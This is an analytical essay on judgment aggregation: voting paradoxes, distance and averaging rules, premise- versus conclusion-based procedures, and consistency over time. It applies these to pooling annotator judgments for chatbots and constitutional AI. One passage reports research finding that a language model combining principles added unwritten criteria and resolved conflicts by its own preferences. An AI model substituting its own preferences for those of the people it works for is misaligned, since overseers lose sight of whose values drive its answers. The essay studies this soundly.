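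This result doesn't apply to the two-thirds rule, which doesn't require the group to accept what its judgments imply. It also doesn't apply to some other groups, because their questions are less tightly connected and they use different standards for different questions. For rankings of three or more options, a rule that settles each pair separately is still an oligarchy, even if it uses different standards for different pairs.

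A developer would be running an oligarchy if its chatbot could assert only what a fixed panel of reviewers unanimously accepted. Any reviewer could stop a claim, but if all the reviewers made the same mistake, no number of people outside the panel could correct it.

Dietrich and List conclude that a group should either stop requiring itself to accept what its judgments imply or, perhaps better, stop settling each question separately.

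### The closest consistent view

Distance-based rules take the second course and consider all the questions together. They list every consistent set of answers, measure how far each one is from each person's own answers, and choose the closest. The usual measure, the Hamming distance, counts the questions on which two sets of answers differ. For the three judges in the contract case, the distances are:

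| Possible ruling | From Judge 1 | From Judge 2 | From Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, no breach, not liable (Judge 1's view) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No contract, breach, not liable (Judge 2's view) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contract, breach, liable (Judge 3's view) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No contract, no breach, not liable | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The majority judgments differ from each judge's on one question, for a total of only three differences, but they don't qualify because they contradict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* shows that the rule ends in a three-way tie. However the court breaks the tie, it adopts all of one judge's judgments.

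With the 101 annotators there is no tie. Giving the answer has a total distance of 132, compared with 136 for calling it accurate but unsafe, 136 for calling it safe but inaccurate, and 171 for calling it neither. The rule therefore gives the answer, although only 35 annotators wanted that. It keeps the judgments that the answer is accurate and that it is safe, which had 68 supporters each, and reverses the judgment against giving it, which had 66. The rule treats all annotators alike and follows the majority whenever the majority judgments are consistent.

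However, the choice of measure can decide the case. Judges 1 and 3 disagree about liability only because they disagree about the breach, yet the Hamming distance counts both disagreements. Slavkovik describes an alternative, the geodesic distance, which counts the steps needed to get from one consistent view to another. By this measure, Judge 3 is one step from each colleague, while Judges 1 and 2 are two steps apart. The totals are 3 each for Judge 1's and Judge 2's views, 2 for Judge 3's and 4 for the last ruling. Judge 3's view has the lowest total, so the defendant is liable without a tie-break.

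These rules also take a lot of computation when there are many questions. A version that needs less computation chooses whichever submitted view is closest to all the others. It always adopts a single person's view, although the choice of person depends on what everyone thinks.

Minimising the total distance can leave a few people very unhappy. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study two alternatives. One minimises the largest distance, which protects the person worst off. The other minimises the gap between the best-off and worst-off people. In the contract case, the first alternative rules out the last option, which leaves Judge 3 at a distance of 3. It doesn't choose among the three judges' views, because adopting any one of them leaves the other two judges at a distance of 2.

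The difference is much greater when a large majority faces a small minority. Suppose 100 annotators find an answer accurate and safe and want to give it, while one annotator disagrees on all three questions. Under the total-distance rule, the chatbot gives the answer. Because that leaves the dissenter at a distance of 3, the rule that protects the worst-off person instead produces a verdict of either accurate but unsafe or safe but inaccurate, which puts the dissenter at a distance of 1 and everyone else at 2. Under this second rule, the chatbot withholds an answer that 100 of the 101 annotators wanted it to give, and it would do so however large the majority was.

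Equalising members' distances from the outcome can be worse still. In one of Botan and colleagues' examples, the group can choose an outcome at distances of 1 and 3 from its two members or another at a distance of 4 from both. The equalising rule picks the second, which both members like less. Botan and colleagues also prove that under either egalitarian rule people can sometimes gain by misreporting their views. An annotator who expected to be in the minority could exaggerate to become the person the rule protects.

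### Averaging degrees of belief

All these methods treat a judgment as a "yes" or a "no". If sources instead state how likely they think each possibility is, a system can average their probabilities. Suppose the three judges are each certain of their own view and get equal weight. The average assigns a probability of one-third each to a contract without a breach, a breach without a contract, and both. The probabilities of a contract and of a breach are therefore two-thirds each, and the probability of liability is one-third.

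These numbers are coherent. Each judge spreads 100% over the possible rulings, so the average also adds up to 100%, and the probability of liability equals the probability that both reasons hold. Each reason can be likely on its own even if both together are unlikely. Every judge's opinion keeps its full weight, and the result, like each opinion, is a set of probabilities over the possible rulings. Averaging works for any number of questions and any pattern of disagreement.

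The problem appears when the system has to answer "yes" or "no". If the court accepts whatever is more than 50% likely, it finds a contract, a breach and no liability, which is the original contradiction. A chatbot may be able to avoid this by acting on the probabilities directly, which a court can't do if it must publish its reasons. If the chatbot gives each of the 101 annotators equal weight, there is a 65% chance that something is wrong with the draft answer, and it can withhold the answer without deciding what is wrong.

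Averaging probabilities can also give different results depending on whether it happens before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one source thinks there is a 90% chance of a contract and, independently, a 90% chance of a breach, while another puts both at 10%. The system then learns that there was a breach. If each source updates first, their probabilities for the contract stay at 90% and 10%, and the average is 50%. If the system averages first and then updates, it gets 82%, because the second source loses most of its weight for having thought a breach unlikely. That may be fair if the source has shown poor judgment about the facts, but the system can't both keep the weights equal and update its own probabilities in the standard way.

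Opinions about values are harder to average, because a divided group and a uniformly doubtful one can have the same average, just as they can have the same reward score. Developers also rarely have probabilities to average, since annotators usually just pick an answer. They can train on the share of annotators who said "yes" instead of the majority's answer, which Coyne considers the better method when the aim is to learn what a community thinks. But the shares are sure to be coherent only if the same people answer all the linked questions. If 70% of one pool call an answer accurate and 70% of another call it safe, only 20% of a third pool might want to give it. In a single pool of consistent people, at least 40% would want to give it.

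### Which routes suppress dissent

Dictatorship and oligarchy are clear cases of suppression, because people outside the ruling group have no influence, no matter how many there are. Screening is also suppression when it removes people for their opinions, but not when it removes careless work. Majority voting suppresses nobody when people's views already line up, but changing people's minds to make their views line up, as an AI mediator might, is suppression.

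A special-support rule gives dissenters a veto, so it doesn't suppress them, although a developer may still suppress them by deleting contested questions from the data. Total-distance rules count everyone equally, so the people who lose are outvoted rather than suppressed, provided that ties don't always go against the same people. The rule that protects the worst-off person suppresses the majority instead, because it gives a large majority less influence than its share. Averaging keeps every source's weight, at least until new evidence arrives.

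A developer can therefore get complete and consistent answers without suppressing anyone, by no longer settling each question separately. This takes more work, because the same people must answer all the linked questions and the developer must compare whole sets of answers. Removing annotators or deferring to the company's own staff takes much less work, so developers may feel pressure to suppress dissent even though consistency does not require it.

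## Voting on reasons or voting on results

A group can stop settling each question separately without having to compare whole sets of answers. It can vote on some of its questions and let those votes settle the others, or leave the others open. Two procedures of this kind go back to the first discussions of the contract case. The premise-based procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the questions into premises (the reasons) and conclusions (the results that depend on them).
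2. Take a majority vote on each premise.
3. Work out the conclusions from the premises that won.

The conclusion-based procedure starts with the same sorting, but the group votes only on the conclusions and takes no position on the premises. The three judges would reach opposite verdicts:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | yes (follows from the reasons) |
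| Conclusion-based | no position | no position | no (2 to 1) |

Voting on the reasons produces the verdict that Judge 3 wanted and the other two judges opposed. The same would happen with the 101 annotators. If they vote separately on whether the draft answer is accurate and whether it is safe, the chatbot gives the answer, though only 35 of them wanted that. If they vote directly on whether to give it, the chatbot withholds it, as the other 66 wanted.

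Premise-based voting favours people whose verdict fits the majority's view of the reasons. These aren't always the people who say "yes" to everything, and sometimes nobody's verdict fits. Suppose a chatbot should refuse a request if it is dangerous, illegal or a breach of privacy. Three annotators would all refuse, each for a different one of these reasons. Every reason then loses by two votes to one, so the chatbot complies with a request that all three would have refused. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) gives the logical form of this case.

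### Justification and accuracy

One argument for voting on reasons is that people bound by a decision are owed a justification, and a court that votes only on the verdict has no reasons of its own to offer. In *Collectivizing Public Reason*, Moen describes how US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome, and then one member of the majority writes the justification. The others in the majority may have voted for different reasons, so the published reasons could be those of a single justice. Slavkovik accepts that silence about the reasons may be good enough in law, but not for judgment aggregation in general. Pettit argues that if a group adopts reasons, citizens can challenge its decision by challenging those reasons.

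Voting directly on the result, however, is quicker, and Moen points out that people usually care more about the result than about the reasons. Some philosophers also think that requiring a group to agree on reasons is too restrictive, since people can support the same law from very different convictions. Moen prefers to have members discuss their reasons, see where the majority judgments conflict and revise their votes. But Moen acknowledges that this puts dissenters at a disadvantage, because people who want the group to adopt their reasons will put forward ones they expect others to accept, and may keep less popular ones to themselves.

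Accuracy gives a stronger argument for voting on reasons, at least where there are facts to get right. List compares the two procedures for people who judge each reason independently and are right more often than not. Suppose each of the 101 annotators is right 60% of the time about accuracy and 60% of the time about safety, and the draft is in fact both accurate and safe. Majorities get both points right about 96% of the time, so voting on reasons nearly always leads to giving the answer. But each annotator has only a 36% chance of accepting both points, so a direct vote on whether to give the answer passes less than 1% of the time.

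The direct vote is better at stopping bad answers. If the draft is accurate but unsafe, premise-based voting gives it about 2% of the time, while the direct vote almost never does. A developer who worries much more about harmful answers than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer the direct vote. This arithmetic applies to a question like the doctor's only if the question has a correct answer that people tend to find.

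List also considers a group that divides the work, so that each person judges only one reason. With two reasons, each gets half as many votes, but specialists can make up for this by being slightly more accurate. In a group of 50 whose members are right 60% of the time, specialists need to be right more than about 64% of the time. However, the group never hears what specialists think about the reasons they weren't assigned. If a reviewer who judges only accuracy thinks a draft is accurate but unsafe, and a reviewer who judges only safety thinks it is safe but inaccurate, the system gives an answer that both would have withheld.

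### Overriding everyone

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, asks how often a group that votes on reasons can reach a result that every member rejects. This happened in the electrocution case, where the decision required all three reasons, so a special-support threshold would have prevented it.

Many decisions have a looser structure, and for these a higher threshold does not help. Suppose a chatbot should give an answer that meets at least three of five criteria. Three annotators all accept the first two criteria, and each accepts a different one of the remaining three. Each annotator therefore counts three criteria and wants to give the answer, but only the first two criteria have a majority, so the group withholds it. If the group lowered the threshold so that one annotator's support was enough for a criterion to pass, three annotators who each accept only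 two criteria, and so want to withhold the answer, could between them pass all five. The group would then give the answer.

Nehring proves that if a decision depends on at least five reasons, and no single reason is necessary or sufficient for it, every procedure other than a dictatorship that settles the reasons one at a time will sometimes overrule a group that is unanimous about the decision. The proof assumes that extra support never counts against a reason and that the group accepts any reason everyone accepts. Dividing the reasons among separate groups of specialists, as with the two reviewers, creates the same risk however simple the decision is.

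According to Nehring, whether it is wrong to overrule everyone depends on whose interests are at stake. Two people are considering an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One thinks the first event is 90% likely and the second 10% likely, and the other thinks the reverse. Each therefore sees a 9% chance of success, which is too low to justify investing. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for both, which gives a 25% chance of success and makes the investment excellent.

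Nehring thinks they should not invest if the money is their own, since both expect to lose money. If they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences no longer matter in themselves, and their opinions serve only as evidence about the two events. Nehring argues that the trustees may then be right to follow the combined evidence, even though either acting alone would be right to refuse.

The distinction also applies to Coyne's roles for annotators. Annotators who supply evidence are like the trustees, and a developer could defend overruling their shared verdict if their judgments on the separate points supported doing so. Annotators who represent the public are more like the investors, because the people they speak for will have to live with the model. Nehring allows that reasons can protect a minority by justifying a better-supported result that only the minority wanted, but this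 justification isn't available when everyone wants the same result.

A group can also change its reasons while keeping its verdict. Nehring examines a rule that chooses the consistent set of judgments whose least popular judgment has the most support. The rule never overrules a unanimous group. In one example, seven judges must decide whether a defendant had a duty of care and was negligent, and damages require both. At first they reject the duty by four to three, accept negligence by four to three and refuse damages by five to two, which is consistent. Then two judges change their minds about the duty, so the panel accepts it by five to two. Majorities now accept both conditions for damages but still refuse damages. The rule resolves this inconsistency by reversing the judgment with the narrowest majority, so the panel declares that the defendant was not negligent, even though the same four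 judges still think the defendant was. Nehring regards the new finding as a rationalisation after the fact.

### Strategic votes

Judge 3's advantage under premise-based voting depends on the other two judges voting honestly. Judge 1 believes there was a contract but no breach, yet the court will find the defendant liable if all three vote honestly. Judge 1 can change the verdict to "not liable" by voting that there was no contract. A judge who cares only about the verdict has no such reason to lie when the court votes on the verdict directly.

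Other aims can make lying worthwhile under the conclusion-based procedure too. In one version, the group also adopts the majority's reasons whenever they fit the verdict. A judge who cared more about having the court recognise the contract than about this defendant could then falsely vote "liable". Moen, drawing on work by Dietrich and List, shows that the two procedures converge when everyone votes strategically. Both give the majority's result if all the members care mainly about the result, and the majority's reasons if they all care mainly about the reasons. Moen doesn't find this especially troubling, since the group still ends up consistent and its members have to learn about one another's views.

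Endriss and colleagues prove that working out whether a lie would succeed under premise-based voting is, in general, NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. They warn against relying on this difficulty to prevent manipulation, and with only two premises anyone can see which lie would help.

Annotators who rate answers could also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one annotator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would produce an average of 5, but a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, closer to what the annotator wants. Using the median instead of the average removes this incentive, because the median is 6 either way. Annotators who don't know how others will vote have less opportunity to manipulate the result, but a developer can't always keep that information from them.

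### Choosing the premises

A more serious objection to premise-based voting is that someone has to decide which questions are the premises. In an example from List, three experts on air pollution divide just as the camps in Dietrich's cabinet did. They judge whether pollution in a city exceeds a certain level, whether exceeding it would raise the risk of lung disease, and whether residents do face a raised risk. The committee votes on two of the questions and derives the answer to the third:

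| Questions put to the vote | Above the level? | Would that raise the risk? | Raised risk? | Same view as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level and its effect | yes | yes | yes | Expert 1 |
| The level and the raised risk | yes | no | no | Expert 2 |
| The effect and the raised risk | no | yes | no | Expert 3 |

Each choice of premises gives a result that matches a different expert's answers on every question. A chair who had seen the votes could therefore pick any of the three reports and still claim to have counted every vote equally. A dissenter has no protection against this, because the procedure has no rule for which questions are premises. Choosing the premises to defeat a particular expert would be suppression, since that expert's votes would count only when they made no difference.

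In this case List sees voting on the level of pollution and its effect as the natural choice, since the raised risk depends on them. Under Nehring's more general test, people should be able to judge the premises independently of one another and before they judge the conclusion. Moral questions often fail this test. Someone may be more certain that a doctor shouldn't lie to a particular patient than of any principle about lying, and may have arrived at the principle by thinking about such patients, so that the verdict on the case serves as the premise.

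### Comparisons and constitutions

An annotator who picks the better of two answers is voting on a result. Nobody has to say why one answer is better, and two annotators can pick the same one for incompatible reasons. In Constitutional AI, people supply principles instead. A model revises its own drafts to fit those principles, then compares answers in place of the annotators. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites as an advantage that the public can read and debate a list of principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. This reasoning resembles Pettit's argument for collective reasons.

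Some of the literature comes close to treating this as a choice between voting on reasons and voting on results. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that Constitutional AI can be read as a move from aggregating preferences to aggregating judgments about principles, and cites List and Pettit. Conitzer and colleagues place Constitutional AI and RLHF at opposite ends of a spectrum, because the first relies entirely on principles and the second uses none. Matching comparisons with the conclusion-based procedure and constitutions with the premise-based one goes a step further and is an interpretation.

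The contract case is only partly like combining people's values in an AI system. The judges agreed on the law and voted on the facts. When the public writes a constitution, it votes on something more like the law, and a model evaluates whether a given answer is respectful or honest. The two premises about the contract also determined the verdict together, whereas "be honest" and "be kind" may favour different answers without determining which to choose. A court can reach a verdict without settling its reasons, but a reward model has to generalise from people's choices to answers they never saw, so it needs some substitute for the reasons they didn't give.

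### A constitution from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to have the public choose a model's principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, though they screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants could propose rules for a chatbot and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's rules. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as requiring the AI to report crimes.

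They then selected statements by their support across opinion groups rather than by simple majority. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score was 0.77. If 95% of the larger group but only half of the smaller one agreed, it was 0.48, even though about 79% of all participants supported the statement.

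The cut-off ended up at 0.723 for a reason unrelated to disagreement. The researchers wanted the public constitution to have as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's existing one, which had 95, so they took statements from the top of the list until they reached that number.

A statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in both groups to pass, so a little over a quarter of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, could block a statement that everyone else supported. The process was closer to the special-support rules that give dissenters a veto than to "a kind of rule by the majority", as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes it.

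The veto kept out statements that the smaller group disliked, and also those that only the smaller group wanted. The researchers considered keeping every statement and weighting it by its votes, but the constitution they used leaves out the divisive ones. Users can still ask about those issues, and the model still has to respond. The participants' veto applied only to principles, so they couldn't veto the model's behaviour where there was no principle.

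There may not have been much dissent to suppress, since participants agreed on most statements. But a group can agree on each statement without anyone in it accepting them all. Even if everyone had voted on everything, 72.3% support for each principle would guarantee only that, for any three principles, at least one person accepted all three. It would not guarantee this for four principles, let alone all 95 ideas. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to handle conflicts between them. They think such trade-offs need much more human input.

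They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did about as well at language and mathematics. Its answers to opinion-poll questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, so no group lost noticeably more than another. The researchers attribute this drop to the model declining to answer more often, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. If so, keeping only shared principles made the model more reluctant to take sides. The researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution.

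### Reasons inferred from results

OpenAI went in the opposite direction when it sought public input on its Model Spec, the document setting out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. A model ranked the same answers according to the Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Where it disagreed, a researcher or another model proposed a new rule that would account for the participants' preferences. OpenAI's internal review then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

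So the public voted mainly on results and OpenAI wrote the reasons, much as a single justice writes them for the Supreme Court's majority. OpenAI didn't check with the participants that the rules matched what they had meant, or settle disagreements among them. It concentrated on preferences the participants shared, and named preferences they didn't share as a subject for future research.

The same participants had also rated possible criteria for a good answer, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published these criteria in two versions in *CoVal*. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, according to one criterion, but include relevant Islamic context,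 according to another. The core version keeps at most four criteria per prompt, chosen because they are highly rated, distinct and compatible, and it includes neither of the two about religion. The researchers say that the core version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

In this case, dissenting views were removed partly for the sake of coherence, but the effect on the scores was small. When Hitzig and colleagues ranked answers with each of the two versions, the rankings agreed on about 90% of pairs, and each matched individual people's preferences a little over 60% of the time. This was a weak test, because the answers to each prompt were a popular answer and two rewrites of it. The two versions might have disagreed more if the answers had differed on the disputed points. It is also unclear how many criteria were dropped because they conflicted with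 others and how many only because they had low ratings.

### What the principles leave open

Once people have chosen the principles, a model still has to turn them into decisions. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much depends on this step. They started from three sets of human comparisons and had language models propose principles that might explain people's choices. For each new pair of answers, a model then identified which answer each principle favoured, if the principle applied.

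The researchers combined the principles in several ways. One method gave each principle a vote and followed the majority, while another had a language model read the whole list and choose an answer. Given the same principles, the two methods agreed only 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the researchers discarded weak principles and rewrote unclear ones, using examples where they had failed, agreement rose to 78.4%.

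Before the rewriting, the language model predicted people's actual choices better than the majority vote did (64.5% against 60.7%). Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared. Clifford and colleagues infer that the model had been making up for a poor list of principles by deciding which ones mattered, adding criteria that nobody had written down and settling conflicts by its own preferences, so some of its accuracy did not come from the constitution.

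The wording of a principle doesn't fix its meaning either. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed about 72% of the time on which answer it favoured. A single model asked twice gave the same judgment about 80% of the time, so noise explains some of the disagreement between models, but not all of it. These experiments tested principles reconstructed from existing data, not ones used to train a model, but the researchers expect the same ambiguity in training.

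Suppose a public constitution requires a model to be both honest and compassionate, and a user asks whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. The constitution contains a principle that supports people who would answer "never" and another that supports people who would answer "sometimes", so the model has to choose which takes priority. It could favor the same group every time without breaking any rule in the constitution, and the other group couldn't point to a vote it had lost. Clifford and colleagues didn't test whether models use this discretion against minorities, so their results show only that this discretion exists.

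Developers may want to leave a model room for judgment. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer constitution contrasts clear rules, which are predictable but can go wrong in unforeseen situations, with judgment, which can adapt. A model that uses more judgment handles new cases better, but it is harder to tell how much the people who chose its principles influenced its answers.

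Conitzer and colleagues sketch a way to return some of this discretion to people. Annotators would rank answers and justify each ranking by saying how well the answers satisfied principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to rate answers on each principle separately, then learn from the rankings how people combine those ratings. Annotators would then have a say in both the reasons and the trade-offs, although whoever wrote the list would have the same power as the chair of the pollution committee.

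## What happens to dissenters when an agent must stay consistent over time

The committee on air pollution voted at one sitting, and its chair could choose which questions would be the premises. Many groups take their linked questions one at a time, over months or years, and then whatever they decided first becomes a premise for what comes later. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a political party that announces in March, after a majority vote, that it won't raise taxes. In June it votes to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to raise other spending as well. Suppose it has three members, each with a consistent view of the budget:

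| | Raise taxes? (March) | Raise defence spending? (June) | Raise other spending? (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | no |
| B | no | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

If the party follows the September vote, it promises to spend more on everything without raising taxes. If it keeps its earlier promises, it has to cut other spending, although B and C, a majority of its present members, want to increase it. B and C then lose to earlier majorities that each of them helped to form, and A gets the answer A prefers on all three questions.

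The order of the votes decides who gets their way. If the party had voted on defence and other spending first, it would have had to raise taxes, as C wanted. If it had voted on taxes and other spending first, it would have had to cut defence, as B wanted. So whoever sets the order has the same power as the chair of the pollution committee. Consistency over time favours those who win the early votes, and it works against a particular dissenter only if someone plans the agenda that way or the dissenter happens to arrive late.

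Pettit argues that any group with a purpose will eventually face such a case, because pursuing the purpose takes many judgments and each one goes on record. He thinks that if the group ignored the clash, its actions would work against one another, its members would drift away, and outsiders would stop taking it seriously. It may occasionally withdraw an old promise to make room for a new majority, but a party that always did so would become a laughing-stock. The group therefore has to keep to its past judgments fairly often, even when a majority now disagrees with them.

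This argument is about credibility, so it applies only where somebody holds the group to its record. Opinion polls may find that the public wants lower taxes but more spending on defence and everything else. Pettit points out that nobody can reproach the public for this, since it never committed to being consistent. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh is more like the public than like the party. It becomes more like the party if it has a long memory, or if its developer publishes the chatbot's views and trains it to keep to them.

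Early decisions can also bind people who had no part in them. Hernandez Flowerman (2024), in *Weakness of Political Will*, gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which is still the same court although all its original members have been replaced. If a developer retrained a model on new annotators' judgments but required it to agree with its old answers, the original annotators would have the same advantage over the new ones that a past court has over a present one.

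### Feedback and refusal

A group can reconsider its old judgments instead of applying them mechanically. In their 2011 book, List and Pettit describe a "straw vote" procedure, in which the group takes a provisional majority vote and checks the result against its record. If the two conflict, the members consider every way of restoring consistency and vote on which one to adopt. The party in Pettit's example could break its promise on taxes, drop the defence increase or cut other spending.

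Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* that the second vote can fail too. Each of the three party members, A, B and C, likes their own position best. If A's second choice is B's position, B's is C's and C's is A's, then every position loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

Feedback works better when members are willing to give way. According to *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019), they may vote against their own views on questions they care less about, to make the group consistent and to win on the questions they care about most. These members haven't changed their minds, but the record now shows a majority for a position that most members may reject. People who consult it later can't tell which votes were concessions.

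Members may also agree to nothing and not act. In *Akrasia, collective and individual*, Pettit calls an agent akratic, or lacking in self-control, when its own beliefs and aims require a response that it fails to make under normal conditions. He argues that a mere collection of people can't be akratic but that an integrated group can. In the electrocution case, for example, a vote on the reasons commits the workers to giving up their pay rise, yet at that moment no worker intends to give it up, and the group can act only through its workers. If they refuse to hand over the money, they escape a decision that all of them opposed, but the group fails to do what it has judged it should do.

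Collective weakness of will doesn't always help dissenters. Hernandez Flowerman applies the idea to governments that have the means to act on climate change but don't, even though a 2019 Pew Research Center survey found that most Americans thought their country was doing too little. Hernandez Flowerman treats a government's will as the whole system that turns people's wishes into policy. That system can break down at many points, and when it does, the majority doesn't get the policy it wants.

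Pettit holds that individuals always decide for themselves whether to act in the group's name. He also thinks that if members know they could leave or object, they consent to a decision by letting it stand.

Annotators can't stop a finished model by quitting, though they could protest or refuse to work on the next one. Their silence therefore isn't endorsement in Pettit's sense, and a developer who wants their consent has to ask for it.

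### Learning something new

When a group learns a new fact, it can ask its members to reconsider and vote again, or it can revise its recorded judgments without consulting them. Dietrich and List (2021), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, call a group dynamically rational if both methods always give the same result.

In their example, three members consider three questions: whether atmospheric carbon dioxide is above a certain level, whether the Arctic ice will melt by 2050 if it is, and whether the ice will melt by 2050. At first all three think carbon dioxide is below that level. Then they learn that it is above it.

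| | Above the level? | If so, will the ice melt? | Will the ice melt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | no, then yes | no | yes |
| Member 2 | no, then yes | yes | no, then yes |
| Member 3 | no, then yes | no | no |
| New majority vote | yes | no | yes |
| Group revises its old majority view | yes | no | no |

Member 1 expects the ice to melt for some other reason. Member 2 accepts the link between carbon dioxide and melting, so after the news that member expects it to melt too. The group's old majority view does not include that link, so the news does not change the group's answer. If the group revises its record without consulting its members, it will still deny that the ice will melt, even though two of its three members now believe it will.

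Dietrich and List prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. It can arise whenever the questions include three or more judgments that clash only in combination, as in the contract case. Every non-oligarchic rule is subject to it if the rule satisfies universal domain and systematicity, does not always give the same answer, and never rejects a judgment because support for it has grown. This holds for every method of revision that accepts new information, changes nothing when that information was already accepted, and keeps consistent views consistent.

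The special-support thresholds that kept the judges from contradicting themselves don't help here, because any uniform threshold short of unanimity fails when the group learns something new. Dictatorship succeeds because the group revises its views exactly as the dictator does. Majority voting also succeeds if more than half the members agree with one another on every question.

Another solution is premise-based voting, in which the group votes on its reasons and derives its conclusions from them. If it revises its judgments in the same order, the two routes can agree. Dietrich and List show that, under some further conditions, only premise-based rules achieve this. But such a group can fail to accept a conclusion it has learned if its premises don't imply it. If the members above treated the first two questions as premises, they could receive proof that the ice will melt and still not record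 it. Similarly, if a dissenter objected that a system's moral principle gave a terrible verdict in some case, the objection would have no effect unless the dissenter could win a vote on the principle itself.

For probabilities, geometric averaging is a cleaner solution. It multiplies the sources' probabilities for each possibility and takes a root. Dietrich and List note that the result is the same whether the sources update before or after the system averages their views. Ordinary averaging put the chance of a contract after news of a breach at 50% or 82%, depending on that order, while geometric averaging gives 50% either way. The drawback is that a source can veto any possibility by giving it a probability of zero. If three judges were each certain of a different ruling, every ruling would be vetoed.

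### Doubts about the group's mind

All this assumes that the record reflects what members thought, but Moen argues that it often won't. He imagines a party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them badly want the party not to support emissions cuts. They don't think the belief commits it to cuts, but to be safe they vote that greenhouse gases don't cause warming, so the party officially denies something that all its members believe.

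The example is a little strained, because the two could have won honestly by outvoting the third on whether warming commits the party to act. Moen replies that they lose little by lying, and that the lie protects them if somebody else lies or changes their mind. A party that had to stay consistent would then rely on the false belief in later decisions, such as those on flood defences. One proposed remedy is to persuade members to care more about the reasons and less about the result, but Moen reports that List and Pettit, who propose it, find it hard to see how a group could do this. Moen concludes that we often understand a group better by studying its members' strategies than by treating it as an agent with beliefs.

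Flanagan accepts the impossibility theorems but draws a different conclusion from List and Pettit, who infer that a rational group's attitudes can't follow from its members' attitudes by any simple rule. Flanagan replies that a group can't speak for itself, so the only way to find out what it intends is to count votes under a rule. If every identifiable group intention follows from a rule, and no acceptable rule guarantees coherence, then group agency isn't wholly rational. Lawyers already accept such incoherence, treating a court as having reached a decision even when the judges' published reasons contain inconsistent majorities. In a 1949 case, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

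If Flanagan is right, groups have less need to overrule their members than Pettit thinks. The argument doesn't easily apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot gives its own answers. Anyone can test what it will say about dying patients without knowing how any annotator voted.

In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) ask whether real groups resemble the ones in the theorem. They interviewed 21 people, most of whom had worked for the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes accounting rules that over a hundred countries have adopted, or for its predecessor. The theorem assumes that members may hold any consistent combination of views, but two men, one of whom was on the board himself, had picked its first fourteen members, and a former member recalled that those chosen were mostly "of like mind". The members still split over valuing assets at current market prices.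 Supporters became known as "space cadets", and they called their opponents "dinosaurs".

The board also broke its own rules on consistency. It withdrew a proposed standard after critics noticed that its definition of a liability conflicted with the board's official framework, but left in force an existing standard with a very similar definition. Alexander and Morley agree that groups ought to be consistent, but they deny that groups reliably are, and they think ordinary facts about individuals explain the failures. The choice of members, made before there was any record to be consistent with, was the main thing that narrowed the range of opinion on this board.

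### Fixed weights

Theories of judgment aggregation cover yes-or-no judgments, but economists more often model an agent as maximizing expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number. It scores each option by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. This is a demanding kind of coherence because it fixes how the agent must trade off any two risks.

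In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its sources' utilities (plus a constant) if three conditions hold. The sources and the group all maximise expected utility, they all agree on the probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every source is. An even gamble between two outcomes must then be worth the average of the two, both to each source and to the group, and only a weighted sum meets this requirement for all of them. If the group must also choose any option that some sources prefer and none opposes, every source can have a positive weight.

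The weights are fixed, so the group never gives a source less weight for having dissented. A minority can even win. In the case of the doctor, if 100 annotators have equal weight and each of the 30 who prefer "sometimes" cares more than two and a third times as much as each of the 70 who prefer "never", the chatbot should say "sometimes". The theorem doesn't provide a way to measure how much people care or to set the weights.

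Fixed weights still disadvantage dissenters. If everyone cares equally, "never" scores 70 and "sometimes" scores 30. Giving each answer in proportion to its support scores only 58, so the system should say "never" to everybody. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the theorem excludes this sort of fairness. When two people have equal claims to something indivisible, the theorem implies that tossing a coin can be no better than handing it to one of them.

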